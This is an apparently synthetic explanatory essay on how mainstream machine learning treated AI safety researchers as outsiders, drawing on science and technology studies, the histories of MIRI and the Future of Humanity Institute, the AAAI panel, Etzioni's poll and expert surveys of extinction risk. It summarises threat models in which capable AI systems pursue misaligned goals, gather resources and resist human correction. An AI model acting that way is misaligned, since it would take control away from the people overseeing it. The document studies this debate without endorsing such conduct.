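# AI safety researchers as outside critics of mainstream machine learning

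## What is outsider expertise, and why is AI safety described in those terms?

Outsider expertise is knowledge relevant to a technical question, held by people whom the institutions in charge of that question do not count as experts. The idea comes from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and contest scientific knowledge, technology and expert authority. STS developed in the 1960s and 1970s at the intersection of sociology, history, philosophy and anthropology, and became known largely for defending critics whom official experts had ignored.

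AI safety looks like another case of outsider expertise. It comprises research and advocacy on preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. For most of its first two decades, its people worked largely outside university computer science, and most AI researchers ignored or dismissed their warnings. Many STS scholars have also become critics, though one might expect them to side with the outsiders. In *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Vassilis Galanos singles out the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, who popularised doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming and who, in Galanos's account, influenced the debate over AI policy between 2014 and 2018. Elsewhere, STS scholars have put a good deal of effort into attacking the same complaint, that the critics of a technology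 do not know how to make it.

### Who is arguing with whom

The other party to the dispute is mainstream machine learning, meaning the profession of researchers who publish at the established AI conferences and work in university departments and company research groups. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data instead of following hand-written rules. The two camps disagree mostly about existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

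Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition would include work on biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They concede that the field's own members often reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) similarly argues that the published research is broader than the popular picture of a field devoted to extinction. Both papers are about how people should use the term. The dispute over outsiders concerns a narrower group, the community that grew out of worry about existential risk and drew much of its money and staff from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the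 most good by calculation. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues study this group as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values, methods and standards for what counts as knowledge. They note that people often contrast it with "AI ethics", the loose collection of researchers and activists who work on the documented, present-day harms of AI.

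As Harding and Kirk-Giannini summarise it, safety researchers argue that as AI systems grow more capable, they will take longer sequences of actions towards distant goals, with less human supervision. They argue that those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, partly because training rewards capture only imperfectly what engineers want, and partly because almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources (instrumental convergence). Sceptical machine learning researchers answer that this argument extrapolates far beyond any system engineers have studied, that the faults of existing systems are ordinary engineering problems, and that people will fix later faults as they appear, as they always have. Safety researchers reply that people may not get a second attempt if a system can resist correction.

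### Knowledge without certificates

Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) use the term lay expertise for relevant knowledge held by people without formal credentials in the field officially responsible for a question. The standard example comes from the sociologist Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 dropped radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, government scientists fenced sheep into test plots. Farmers warned that hill sheep lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

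The farmers were right about sheep, but they had no such advantage on soil, where the scientists made their larger mistake. The scientists predicted that contamination would fall within three weeks because they relied on a model of clay soils, which lock caesium in. The hills have acid peat, from which plants take caesium up again. Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known contamination would last and had warned the government, which did not listen to them either. The official advisers therefore passed over critics with formal credentials as well as critics without them.

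Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, dislike the phrase "lay expertise" because a layman is by definition not an expert, so the phrase suggests that anybody might be one. They call people like the farmers experience-based experts and insist that they form small specialist groups and are not spread through the population at large. They also distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialist field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently without being able to do its work. A reporter who has followed a football club for twenty years can talk tactics with the manager but can't play like the players, so the reporter has interactional expertise and the players have contributory expertise. Collins and Evans drew the distinction from their own field, where sociologists who spend years among physicists learn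 to hold a serious conversation about gravitational waves without being able to detect them.

They argue that the Cumbrian farmers had contributory expertise that in some respects exceeded that of the ministry's scientists. Combining the two bodies of knowledge required only one side to have enough interactional expertise to absorb what the other knew. The scientists were in the better position to acquire it but showed little interest. In the United States, AIDS treatment activists acquired it themselves by learning the language of clinical trials. Wynne disputed the scheme, but its vocabulary remains in use.

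It also moves the line between experts and everybody else. Collins and Evans separate specialists in the matter at hand from non-specialists, whether certified or not, while the older picture separated certified scientists from the public. They therefore place scientists who speak outside their own specialism among the ordinary citizens. On this view, skill at building a language model does not by itself give anyone authority on whether a far more capable system would escape control. The distinction matters in practice, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of the AI experts who answered its survey did not know the term "instrumental convergence". But a philosopher does not gain authority by worrying about the question either, because expertise requires something to have experience of. Whether anybody can have experience of machines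 that do not yet exist is a hard question, and the scheme offers little help with it. Collins and Evans rule out astrology, despite the skill needed to draw up a chart, but admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to tell which fields count.

### Framing

Who counts as an expert depends on which question someone chooses to ask, a choice that STS scholars call framing. Suppose a council is considering a bypass around a village. If it asks how many minutes drivers will save, the traffic engineers are the experts and a count of vehicles is the evidence. But shopkeepers know things the engineers do not about how the bypass would affect the village, and the vehicle count does little to settle that question.

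A sharper case comes from Cumbria, where the contaminated hills lie close to Sellafield, a large nuclear complex. A reactor fire there in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much the same ground. Officials treated the origin of the caesium as a problem in physics. Two forms of the element decay at different speeds, so their ratio shows the age of the material. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample. On that basis officials cleared Sellafield. When Wynne asked farmers why they did not believe this, many of them talked about the 1957 fire and the secrecy that followed. He first thought they were not answering his question, but later realized they were explaining why they distrusted the people who did the measuring. The history of the fire was the best evidence they had for judging whether to trust those people. Officials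 later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources that included weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The admission does not prove the farmers' wider suspicions, some of which were far-fetched, but it does show that by considering Sellafield's history they took account of something the officials had left out.

AI risk has the same feature. Whether a system trained by current methods will behave reliably in use is a question for machine learning, but whether a company should build a system more capable than the people who oversee it is partly a question about institutions, incentives and acceptable risk. That second question does not belong to machine learning alone.

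### Symmetry and boundary work

STS scholars have two further tools for studying a dispute once it is under way. The first is symmetry, the rule that beliefs held to be true and beliefs held to be false should have the same kinds of explanation. The sociologist David Bloor stated it in 1976 in a passage that *SOCI 325*, a course in the sociology of science, reproduces for its students. Suppose one sister accepts a vaccine and another refuses it. An asymmetrical account explains the first sister's decision by the evidence and the second's by the influence of her friends. A sociologist following the rule asks the same questions about both: whom they trust, what their doctors told them, and what happened the last time either of them was ill. The rule covers how sociologists explain a belief, not whether the belief is correct, a limit that people outside the field easily miss. Nerlich (2021),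 who writes about science and language on a University of Nottingham blog, admitted that she had never quite understood the principle.

Scott, Richards and Martin (1990) argued in *Captives of Controversy* that a symmetrical analysis of a scientific controversy, however neutral in intent, is almost always more useful to the side with less scientific credibility. An analyst who declines to say that the orthodox side prevailed because it was right deprives that side of its strongest argument and gives the challengers the equal hearing they lacked. Collins agreed in *Captives and Victims* (1991) that participants will see a neutral analyst as being on the side of the underdog, and objected only to the conclusion that trying to be neutral is therefore pointless. Martin reported in *Captivity and Commitment* (1998) that, of the original paper's three conclusions, critics had contested and misread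 the one about which side benefits from symmetrical analysis.

If the pattern is that regular, attention from STS scholars should have helped AI safety, which had little credibility among AI researchers for years. But Galanos's account does little to help it. Either some STS scholars have applied symmetry less evenly to AI safety than to other subjects, or AI safety was not the weaker side in the way that mattered to them.

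Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, uses the term "boundary work" for what scientists say and do to mark some people or claims as outside science. He observed that philosophers have never agreed on what separates science from everything else, yet schools teach chemistry and not alchemy, and public funders support some physicists but no psychics. These everyday distinctions affect who gets jobs, grants and a respectful hearing. Scientists also draw the line differently depending on the rival. John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist and lecturer, had to distinguish science from both religion and practical engineering. Gieryn found that scientists in such a position can present their work as empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, whichever helps their case.

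*Facing AI extinction* (2023), a New Scientist article by an AI researcher, describes something close to this in his own profession. After several cycles of hype had come to nothing, he writes, most AI researchers stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. When outsiders raised the worry again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their fears as science fiction. This is one insider's recollection, and he shares the worry. Even if he is right about his colleagues, boundary work explains how a profession excludes a claim but leaves open whether the claim deserved to be excluded. Nineteenth-century Edinburgh argued over whether phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, was a science, and its rejection is now seen as right. AI safety researchers also do boundary work when they treat research on bias or privacy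 as marginal to safety.

### Three ways of being outside

"Outsider" can mean someone who lacks credentials, someone who holds a minority view, or someone who lacks power or money. People confuse these because they often occur together, but one can occur without the others. The Cumbrian farmers had no scientific qualifications and no power over the ministry, but their suspicion of Sellafield was common among their neighbours. Collins and Evans describe Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field of cold fusion, as immensely well qualified, yet he kept believing in it after the rest of the profession had given up. Musk, if Galanos is right, knew almost nothing about programming AI but had a great deal of influence over what governments discussed.

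Each condition also gives a different reason to listen to a critic, or not to. If a critic lacks a degree, it matters whether experience has taught them what the degree would have. A minority view has to be judged on its arguments, and most minority views in science turn out to be wrong. Powerlessness has nothing to do with knowledge, since people who will bear the consequences of a decision have a claim to be heard whether or not they understand the chemistry. Collins and Evans deliberately separate the rights that come from expertise from the rights that come from having a stake. The farmers could appeal to both, which makes them a persuasive example but a somewhat misleading model for other cases.

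AI safety researchers were outsiders in some of these respects and not in others, and their position shifted over time. The evidence on credentials is mixed. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem and shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. But *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a sociological study of who publishes on AI safety, finds people with hybrid credentials who connect the academic and commercial worlds. On minority status, *Diary of a Doomer*, one researcher's memoir of twelve years of arguing about AI risk, recalls that AI safety was only establishing itself as a legitimate research area within machine learning when he began his doctorate, and that this did not bring the consensus he had hoped for.

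The comparison with the farmers is weakest on money and influence. One of the experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said of meetings meant to bring AI safety and AI ethics together that "the safety groups have money and presence". Ahmed and colleagues, according to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), remark on how much influence over policy a relatively small group has gained. A movement can lack standing in a profession yet have ample funds and access to officials, and STS scholars cannot learn how to treat such a movement from the case of the sheep farmers.

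## How far outside mainstream machine learning did AI safety stand?

The worry that machines might escape human control began among people who helped create computing. Alan Turing, who developed the theory of the general-purpose computer, raised it in the early 1950s. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), raised it in 1960. A few years later I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that surpassed its designers could design a better machine, each better machine could design another, and humans would soon fall far behind.

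*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 magazine article by the political scientist Dafoe and the computer scientist Russell, credits Wiener with clearly stating the problem. People who deploy a machine more intelligent than themselves, and give it an objective, may get results they can neither predict nor undo. Dafoe and Russell also name Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field of AI, among those who pointed to such risks, and say that as far as they know, none of these people thought superintelligent machines were close.

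AI safety started as speculation by people of the highest technical standing, unlike the Cumbrian farmers' complaint, which started from local knowledge that the experts lacked. For decades hardly anyone pursued it. Its origin is weak evidence that the worry is sound, and later writers do not acquire Turing's expertise by agreeing with him. Dafoe and Russell produced the list in reply to an AI researcher who had told readers to trust "the people who should really know", and the famous names served as credentials.

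### A movement grows up elsewhere

Most of the people who took the idea up again around 2000 worked outside computer science departments. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year. According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, its original aim was to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system more capable than people at any mental task. It turned to countering the risks in 2005, after its staff realised that such a system might do people great harm. But Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation with close ties to effective altruism, found that the institute was already writing at length in 2001 about value alignment, the problem of getting a powerful system to pursue what people actually want. Presumably the founders first saw alignment as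 one of the problems they would have to solve to build such a system.

For several years the institute did little technical research. It wrote for the public, built relationships with intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit. It made mathematics its main focus only in 2013, when it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An AI researcher who came across it in 2008 would have found essays and conference talks but no body of results to assess.

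The other early centre was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in the mid-2000s to study existential risks, including those from AI. Bostrom had already popularised the field's best-known thought experiment in a 2003 philosophy paper. In it, a sufficiently intelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, without any ill will towards them. Unlike Yudkowsky, Bostrom was a professor at a prestigious university, and he was an outsider only because his field was philosophy.

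The two groups talked to each other on mailing lists for more than a decade, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew largely on ideas from both. From the late 2000s, much of the discussion also took place on LessWrong, a shared blog built around a long series of Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. Its readers came to call themselves rationalists. They valued calculation and a willingness to accept uncomfortable conclusions, and they had their own vocabulary and etiquette.

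Campos and Schiff report the criticism that only a minority of members at both institutes had a background in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems. They also point out that several of the concepts lasted. AI safety researchers still talk about "agents", "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a system's readiness to let people correct it).

Academics who remember the period mostly talk about the people associated with AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion, a reaction they can have without hearing any arguments. But Krueger has also written that LessWrong endorsed unsubstantiated claims, such as that AI systems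 will be rational agents, and that this led more established researchers to think its users very confident and very ignorant. That objection was to the claims themselves, and a fair-minded reader might have shared it. Krueger and Saphra were looking back after the field had become fashionable, so their remarks are better evidence of the general mood than of how many researchers ever looked closely.

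### The AAAI panel

The profession responded formally in 2008 with a presidential panel on long-term AI futures at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society in the United States. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Oren Etzioni and Andrew Ng but nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. The panel's terms of reference covered the "myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long term.

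The AAAI panel on long-term AI futures split into three groups, on long-term outcomes, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. Its members corresponded for several months and then met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. They chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, said that August that the panellists were on the whole sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The long-term group suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were and directing their attention to shorter-term problems.

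The same group still agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do, which is close to what AI safety researchers wanted. Some members thought somebody should define "intelligence explosion" properly, so that technical work could establish how likely its different versions were.

The panel's interim report is weaker at explaining why people held their views. It attributes the worry to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors, and names Isaac Asimov and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and author who popularised the singularity. The panellists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but the report does not mention Good or Wiener, whose standing would have made the worry harder to present as a popular one. It also explains the two sides' beliefs differently, contrary to Bloor's rule of symmetry. It traces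 the public's fear to popular novels and films about robots out of control, but attributes the scientists' "overall comfort" to a "rationale". The panel wanted to share this rationale with the public, but the interim report never sets it out.

The interim report's closest thing to an argument is a remark about speed. Horvitz and Selman wrote that biologists in 1975 had to respond urgently to rapid developments, whereas AI had made fairly steady progress, at a pace its own researchers found rather disappointing. This is a reasonable ground for giving the problem low priority if dangerous machines are very far away, but it has no bearing on whether people could control such a machine once somebody built it. The report is a short summary, and the panellists may have made better arguments in their discussions.

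The panel did not object to speculation as such, since it was willing to act ahead of the evidence on other problems. Its group on nearer-term problems discussed criminals or hostile governments using AI to build malware that would study its victims for a long time and then act in secret. To the chairs' knowledge nobody had done this yet, but the panel still urged research on defences. This case did require less extrapolation, because malware already existed and humans would be behind the attacks.

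In the slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that the warnings about risk in 2009 "came from outside AI" and that the panellists found them too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. Five years on, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about how fast AI was advancing. He gave several reasons, mainly that machines were at last beginning to see and hear. Neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, worked well once people had far more data and computing power, and the field had not predicted this.

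The panel's lack of concern had therefore rested on a forecast that the profession revised within about five years. Selman did not say how large his "good fraction" was, and a researcher can expect faster progress without expecting a loss of control. But he now favoured building safeguards into AI systems, including separate modules to monitor them as they ran. He listed this under the heading "Friendly AI by design" and credited Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who wrote the reply to Etzioni with Dafoe. Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "friendly AI" years earlier. A single slide is thin evidence, and Russell may well have reached the idea independently, but it is what one would expect if a claim became respectable when a respected insider made it.

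Horvitz also kept the subject under discussion within the profession. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced the study, known as AI100, back to the panel and its three groups, one of which had looked at "more speculative long-term outcomes". By 2014, mainstream AI had an institution for studying the question, although the people who had pressed it hardest for a decade did not run it.

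### Famous names

Warnings about AI reached the newspapers in 2014. That December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) attributed the sudden media interest to recent remarks by Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking and to Bostrom's new book. Bill Gates soon joined Musk and Hawking in voicing concern.

In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) uses the term "expanding experts" for people whose expertise in their own fields is undeniable, and who carry its prestige into a field where their knowledge is doubtful. Galanos compiled a chronology of their statements in the press between 2014 and 2018 and traced their impact on government policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. According to Galanos, AI experts were largely absent from the debate. Galanos recommends that governments bring AI experts into policymaking,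 and that researchers study the networks connecting the prestigious commentators with the new institutes that study future risks.

The history of AI safety does not fit well with a story of ignored outsiders. The farmers in Wynne's study could not get the ministry to listen to them about fences. By contrast, a claim that most AI researchers thought far-fetched, and that the AAAI panel had wanted to talk the public out of, reached official papers because a physicist and some billionaires repeated it. The people who first made the argument had little standing in the discipline, but by 2014 their allies had more access to the press than almost any computer science professor.

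It is also awkward for the other side, because Galanos recommends what official experts usually recommend, that governments listen to certified specialists. This is reasonable under Collins and Evans's scheme, which treats a physicist who speaks about AI as an ordinary citizen. But the scheme would also have Galanos ask what the AI specialists specialised in. Experts were also never entirely absent among the worried. Russell, a professor of computer science, shared the worry and founded a research centre for it at Berkeley in 2016.

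Showing that Musk knew little about AI does not weaken the argument he was repeating. Galanos's evidence is useful for showing who got a hearing, but a newspaper warning followed by a passage in a policy paper does not establish that the warning caused the passage. Governments had plenty of other reasons to start writing about AI after 2014.

Researchers answered the celebrities by questioning their expertise and by disputing their claims, often at the same time. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), a blog post by a former Microsoft employee, opens with the observation that Musk, Hawking and Gates are not AI researchers and the question of what "actual AI researchers" think. This is a mild and sensible instance of boundary work in Gieryn's sense. The post then quotes Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI. He argues that the dystopian vision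 confuses intelligence with autonomy, since a program can be extremely good at answering questions or playing a game without having purposes of its own or the ability to act on them.

Dafoe and Russell reply to Etzioni that the risk comes from giving a very capable system an objective that does not quite match what people want, and does not require the machine to wake up and become malevolent. Etzioni is right that intelligence does not force a system to act by itself. But whether systems do so depends on what engineers choose to build and what customers will pay for, so his argument is reassuring only as long as people choose not to build autonomous systems.

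### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are researchers honoured by the association for sustained contributions to AI, usually over ten years or more. The question was when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's words as "an intellect that is much smarter than the best human brains in practically every ...". AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records the result, based on replies from 80 fellows (41 per cent). The percentages are Etzioni's, and the head counts are calculated from them.

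| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the figures that September in *MIT Technology Review*. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and by that standard 74 of the 80 supported his view. He concluded that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

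The poll does not support that conclusion, because it asked when superintelligence would arrive and not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had taken part and ticked "more than 25 years", and his answer was counted as evidence that he was not worried. He and Dafoe remarked that the headline could equally have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was near, and thought that the surveys he cited gave too little weight to late dates.

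Bostrom's own survey had asked about danger. Among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. (Later and much larger surveys of machine learning researchers are a better guide to opinion in the field than either of these.)

The poll does support a weaker claim. If most senior researchers thought superintelligence was at least a generation away, they had a reason to work on other things, and this was probably the most common reason they did. Dafoe and Russell reply that people don't ignore climate change just because its worst effects are decades away. The comparison works if early research on controlling a superintelligent system would be useful once one was built, but in 2016 many researchers doubted that, because nobody knew what the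 system would look like.

Both sides assumed that the opinions of leading AI researchers were the ones that mattered. Bostrom had surveyed them, Etzioni surveyed them again, and Dafoe and Russell accused Etzioni of misreading the answers. The advocates of AI safety wanted the experts' support, whereas the farmers in Cumbria had rejected the authority of the people doing the measuring.

Etzioni's article also quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. When Dafoe and Russell complained, Etzioni wrote that he should not have used the remark and that he had apologised to Bostrom. The comparison contains no argument, and it shows how far a member of the profession felt free to go when speaking anonymously about a philosopher.

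### What happened when professors read the work

Polls and press articles could show what AI researchers thought of AI safety concerns in general, but very few of those researchers had examined the research motivated by these concerns. In 2016 Open Philanthropy paid some of them to review MIRI's work, because MIRI was seeking funding and Open Philanthropy could not judge the quality of the work itself.

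MIRI chose five recent papers and results that it thought noteworthy, all on "highly reliable agent design", the attempt to work out mathematically how an ideal reasoner should behave. Open Philanthropy commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It also used four of its own technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who were already interested in AI risk. One staff member spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the research programme, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

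The two sets of reviewers had different jobs. According to the funder's email to MIRI, reproduced in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), the outsiders would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new, how hard they were to get, and how much they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. The advisers, not the outsiders, were asked whether the work would reduce the danger from AI.

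Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the three papers that were already public. The best-received paper concerned a program that must prove a new version of itself is sound before installing it. Gödel showed that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot prove its own consistency, so the obvious method fails. The paper gets around this by allowing only a fixed number of updates. A version good for n updates can approve one good for n − 1, but each extra update requires a stronger mathematical assumption. The outside reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project at once, though the reviewer noted that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

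The next paper dealt with uncertainty about mathematics. Under ordinary probability theory, the chance that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7 must be either 0 or 1, since the digit is already fixed. Someone who has not calculated it would sensibly say one in ten. The paper defined a property that such guesses should have as a reasoner thinks for longer, and gave an algorithm that has it. One reviewer saw no reason why that property was the right one. The reviewer also pointed out that the algorithm's running time was doubly exponential and that a user who stopped it early would not know how close its guess was to the final value. The same reviewer, who had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, added that the authors were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". The other reviewer was not extremely impressed but said that others might be.

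The last paper fared worst. It studied how a forecaster can learn when the right answers arrive after longer and longer delays. In general this is impossible. If the answer to question n takes a time exponential in n to arrive, then after T questions the forecaster has seen only about log T answers and can't tell which method of prediction works. The paper therefore assumed that one of the available methods was the best possible and proved that the forecaster would eventually match it. One reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem but suspected they could be fixed, and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two.

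These were reasoned rejections. The reviewers worked through the proofs, cited literature missing from the papers, and praised the parts they liked. Their favorite paper had appeared at an established conference on theorem proving, so MIRI could satisfy a specialist community when it wrote for one. Even the reviewer who complained about sensibilities was enthusiastic about the general area.

Soares, then MIRI's director, accepted much of the criticism. He granted that the proof was lax, and a colleague posted clarifications. On other points he thought the reviewers were applying the wrong standard. MIRI was trying to improve on ideal reasoners that no computer could run, so he saw a doubly exponential running time as good news because it meant a computer could run the algorithm in principle. MIRI's position outside the mainstream was also partly its own choice. Soares wrote that it deliberately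 picked questions that did not fit established methods, and that this was partly why it worked as a non-profit instead of in a university.

He had also written down his predictions beforehand, which is rare and to his credit. He expected mostly lukewarm reviews and got them. But he gave the self-updating paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good review, and he said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. Yudkowsky had offered a more general defence before any review came in, arguing that the ideas that eventually make AI safe would probably be so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think anybody could have had them. This may be true, but people whose ideas are simple because they lack substance can make the same argument, so it doesn't help a funder tell the two apart.

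Open Philanthropy's four advisers agreed that MIRI's programme was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within twenty years by deep learning, the method based on large neural networks. Open Philanthropy judged MIRI's total output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most favourable adviser. So by 2016 the sharpest doubts about the best-known AI safety organisation came from people who shared its fears but thought it had too little to do with machine learning. Only one of its staff, a recent recruit, had much hands-on experience of machine learning.

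Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's idiosyncratic and undiplomatic writing had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and had left some reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. If this is right, the divide between mainstream AI and AI safety also deterred some mainstream researchers who would have liked to study the problem. The evidence is one funder's impression, given without specific examples.

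### Money without standing

An ordinary research council would probably have declined the application based on these reviews. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead. It explained that few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, that MIRI had worked on the problem when hardly anybody else did, and that it was good for somebody to concentrate on how the standard approaches might go wrong. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

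Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a much larger grant to MIRI than it had the year before, $3.75 million over three years, which it expected to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was one very positive review of MIRI's newer work on "logical induction", a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was generally regarded by the machine learning community as outstanding, which mattered just as much to the funder. Most of the advisers remained doubtful. Open Philanthropy later made a further grant of about $2.65 million over two years.

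MIRI was better funded than many university groups, though machine learning researchers mostly ignored or disliked its work. Its funder shared its values and was prepared to overrule a set of unfavourable reviews, but the good opinion of one highly regarded mainstream machine learning researcher persuaded the funder to be generous.

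## Did machine learning researchers agree that the warnings were wrong?

Surveys of machine learning researchers show no agreement that the warnings were wrong. Most researchers ignored AI safety, but this does not mean they had examined the warnings and rejected them. The typical survey respondent has put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent. But when another team asked researchers what worries them most about AI, very few mentioned extinction. Each team thinks the other asked the wrong question.

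### Asking for a probability

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed leading researchers. The figure from that survey covered bad as well as extremely bad outcomes, and "bad" can mean much less than extinction. The hundred most-cited researchers are also a small group.

Katja Grace has led four waves of a much larger survey for AI Impacts, a research group concerned with existential risk. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the best-known wave, which 2,778 researchers answered that October. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, offered them $50 each, and told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress. It asked them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species.

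The 1,321 people who got this version gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study that reused the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates. Since half the respondents answered 5 per cent or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent. The 5 per cent figure is therefore the middle of a wide spread of answers, not a view that most researchers share.

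Many respondents also thought that both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were possible. About 68 per cent thought that machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least the same chance to extremely good outcomes.

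AI Impacts knew from earlier rounds of its survey that small changes in wording affected the answers, so it wrote three versions of the extinction question and assigned them at random. One asked about the general risk, another added "within the next 100 years", and the third asked only about catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. The first two versions each had a median of 5 per cent, while the third had a median of 10 per cent. These medians are inconsistent as a group judgement, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, but no individual contradicted themselves, since different people answered each version. Naming a cause probably made the danger easier to imagine.

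AI Impacts ran the fourth wave of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 when a modest share of respondents change their minds. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

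| Wave | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year with even odds of machines outdoing people at every task |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% (asked about "extremely bad" outcomes) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 |

The dates depend on wording even more than the probabilities do. In the fourth wave, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. Portfolio reports that the survey team cannot fully explain the 56-year difference. In 2023 the difference was 69 years.

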